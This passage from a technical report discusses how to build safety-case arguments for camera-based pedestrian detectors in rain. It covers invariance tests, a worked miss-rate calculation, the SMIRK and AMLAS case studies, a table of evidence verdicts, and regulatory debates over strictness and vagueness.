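Loba and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 treats building the argument as work that continues throughout the system's life cycle. They consider it common in the car industry for engineers to finish everything else first and then assemble an argument from the documents they happen to have. Such an argument tends to be shaped by the available evidence, a bias that they say has contributed to severe accidents in aviation.

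They therefore want engineers to develop the argument together with the system and revise it as both mature. A preliminary version should exist once the requirements do. Having this early version would particularly help with invariance tests. If the developers write down in advance that a test has to support a claim about rain up to 2 mm/h within a stated tolerance, they cannot later choose a different claim to fit the result.

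### An argument for rain

Suppose the developers claim that, in rain of up to 15 mm/h, the detector reports a pedestrian at 26 metres or more in all but 3 of 1,000 encounters. All figures in this example are illustrative. A short argument for this claim could have five parts.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Can an invariance test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 metres is early enough on a wet road | Braking tests with worn tyres | No, it does not involve the brakes |
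| The test data resemble rain on customers' roads | Measured rainfall, with many drives, streets and windscreens | No, it depends on this claim |
| The miss rate is at most 0.003 | 998 independent encounters in real rain without a miss | Only in light rain, and only together with the miss rate in dry weather |
| Nothing unexpected happens between the tested intensities | A severity sweep | Partly, at the light end |
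| The claim does not extend to heavier rain, and the driver knows this | The manual and tests of the warning | No |

The third row deserves a closer look because this is where an invariance test can do some real work. Let m₀ be the miss rate in dry weather, l the share of all pedestrians whom the detector finds in the dry image but loses in the rainy one, and g the share it finds only in the rainy one. The miss rate in rain is then

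m₀ + l − g ≤ m₀ + l.

A paired test measures l. If m₀ is at most 0.001 and l is at most 0.002, the miss rate in rain is at most 0.003. To show this with an error probability of 2.5% for each bound, the developers need 3,688 independent dry encounters without a miss and 1,843 pairs without a loss. They can make the pairs by adding rain to the same dry recordings. Because 70% of encounters happen on clear days, they need about 5,300 unselected encounters to collect the dry recordings. Collecting 998 encounters in real rain would take about 8,300.

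The saving is smaller than one might hope, and it depends on the synthetic rain affecting the detector at least as much as real rain does, which no number of pairs can verify. This is plausible for a drizzle that barely changes the image, provided the developers have compared some real drizzle with the synthetic kind, but implausible for heavy rain, because the formula leaves out too many of its effects. The result also covers only daylight, because all the original recordings come from clear days. If the developers measure only agreement, they learn nothing about m₀, so they can't rule out that rain doubles the detector's misses even when it agrees with itself 96.5% of the time.

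An assessor can test the argument by looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is correct. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) makes defeaters an explicit part of the diagram, and the developers have to refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For example, "The windscreen was dry in every test" would be a defeater for the claim about 15 mm/h. The developers could run tests with a wet windscreen or restrict the claim.

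### SMIRK, a published safety case

Complete public safety cases for learned pedestrian detectors are hard to find. The best-known is for SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian emergency braking that runs in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, together with the code. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that builds the argument in six stages, covering the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

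In SMIRK, when the radar detects something on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The car brakes only if the network finds one and a further check, called a safety cage, does not reject the image as too different from the training data. Borg and colleagues wrote performance requirements for the network and reported its results separately for groups such as children and running pedestrians.

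The safety case deliberately covers only a minimal operational design domain, a simulated country road in daylight and clear weather. Excluding bad weather was legitimate, and it made it possible to complete an argument that would otherwise have been unmanageable. But the safety case contains no evidence for rain, darkness or low sun, so nobody can cite it as proof that AMLAS works for those conditions.

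The safety cage does not close this gap either, because it is designed to prevent unnecessary braking. When it rejects an image, the car does not brake. The cage would probably classify a camera image full of raindrops as unfamiliar. If the example car used the same design, the cage could discard a correct detection of a pedestrian in the rain.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, see three limitations in AMLAS. Its evidence is complex and expensive to produce, it concentrates on development rather than operation, and engineers do most of the work by hand. Their own template divides a system's life into requirements, testing and deployment. In each phase, engineers check six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues apply the template to a driving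 system in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to steering.

For a rain test, the heading "measurement" would remind engineers to check the rain gauge, and "materials" might remind them to check the training images. These reminders are useful, but Chen and colleagues also hope that the template will make a safety case complete. That seems too optimistic, because even with an "environment" heading, someone still has to think of low sun on a wet road.

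Loba and colleagues apply their own method to an argument about how an automated vehicle responds when it leaves its operational design domain. Published work of this kind shows how to structure an argument about weather limits, but not what an assessor would accept.

### Which invariance evidence is good enough

Assessors' decisions are rarely public. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps its confidential safety analysis and lets the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's offices. The technical service's full report goes to the authority, and only a shorter set of results accompanies the approval certificate. Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, but the reasoning about rain and glare behind that approval does not seem to be public. There also seems to be no public case in which an official assessor accepted or rejected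 an invariance test for weather.

The verdicts in the table therefore have weaker support. "Documented judgement" means that researchers reached the verdict about their own data, "stated rule" means that it follows from a requirement in a regulation, and "inference" means that it follows from how the test works. The stated rules come from the EU regulation and bind only manufacturers of fully automated vehicles, but an assessor could reasonably use them for the example car.

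| Evidence | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired recordings in real drizzle, with labels and a tolerance derived from the braking distance | Adequate support for a claim about drizzle | The pedestrian remains visible, so the output should not change | Inference |
| Camera turned by one degree, with every box expected to shift by one degree | Adequate support for a claim about small misalignments | The correct change is known in advance | Inference |
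| Photoshop fog and rain, with the reported errors checked by hand | Adequate for finding weaknesses | Only 130 of 6,339 reported steering errors were false alarms | Documented judgement (Tian and colleagues) |
| Unchanged output in dense fog or a downpour | Inadequate alone | Lost information should lower the detector's confidence | Inference |
| Synthetic rain that nobody has compared with physical tests | Inadequate | The manufacturer has to show that virtual and physical results correlate | Stated rule |
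| A pass in simulation with no physical test | Inadequate | Simulation cannot replace the required physical tests | Stated rule |
| A tolerance chosen after seeing the results | Inadequate | A loose enough tolerance lets any detector pass | Inference |
| High agreement on images without labels | Inadequate alone | Pedestrians missed in both images do not count | Inference |
| A threshold set in clear weather and reused in rain, tested on a dozen sequences | Undecided | The data are too few to show either a pass or a failure at strict limits | Documented judgement (Patel and Jung) |
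| A pass with a previous camera | Inadequate until reassessed | Changes to sensor components need further assessment | Stated rule |
| Invariance to every listed condition, offered as proof for unlisted ones | Inadequate | Nobody can vary a condition that nobody has thought of | Inference |

A team could reasonably dispute some of these verdicts. For example, a detector that also uses radar can have good reason to report a pedestrian in dense fog with unchanged confidence. The table applies to a detector that relies on its camera alone.

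### Too strict or too vague?

Manufacturers' most public complaint about strictness concerns FMVSS 127. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, argued in 2024 that cars with available technology could not practically avoid every collision in the required tests, and it challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The complaint did not depend on weather, which the tests exclude.

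A similar objection to the statistics is that developers should not need 998 independent encounters per condition for a brake that can only help the driver. If the work delays the brake by a year, more pedestrians may die than the tests save. Chen and colleagues make a milder version of this point, saying that traditional safety cases are expensive and slow innovation. The objection has some force for emergency braking, where the alternative is a human driver with no help, but it is much weaker for a driverless vehicle, whose passengers and surrounding pedestrians have nobody else to rely on.

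The UN guidance does not yet settle how much statistical evidence to ask for. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the number of users in one kind of test, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For another kind of test, it proposed on the same day to encourage manufacturers to explain their participant numbers with calculations. SAE, an engineering association, suggested that a weakness should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the declared domain justify doing so. For the example car, that would require weighting the misses in low sun by how often low sun occurs, which would bring back the problems with averages.

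Other critics find the demands too vague. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace safety from the whole vehicle down to the AI component without giving them a specific method. Their team includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, so the complaint comes from industry as well as academia. They also think people exaggerate what is special about AI, because any system that drives on public roads, with or without a neural network, will meet conditions its developers did not foresee. For weather, this means that much of the missing guidance is about how to describe rain and glare, and a hand-written detector would need that guidance too.

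Regulators seem to agree that work remains. The GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listing for 2 October describes a European Commission outlook that still includes the suitability of safety cases and the generation of evidence for them among the items for further consideration.

The two complaints are compatible, because a rule can demand a lot of evidence without specifying what kind. Regulators could standardise the measurements without setting a pass mark, by requiring manufacturers to report rainfall along the line of sight, sun angles relative to the camera, the number of independent drives and the date they set each tolerance. An assessor could then compare two detectors' results in the rain, which is nearly impossible at present even with access to both safety cases. A fixed miss rate for rain would be a poor remedy, since the tolerable rate depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and how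 often it meets pedestrians.
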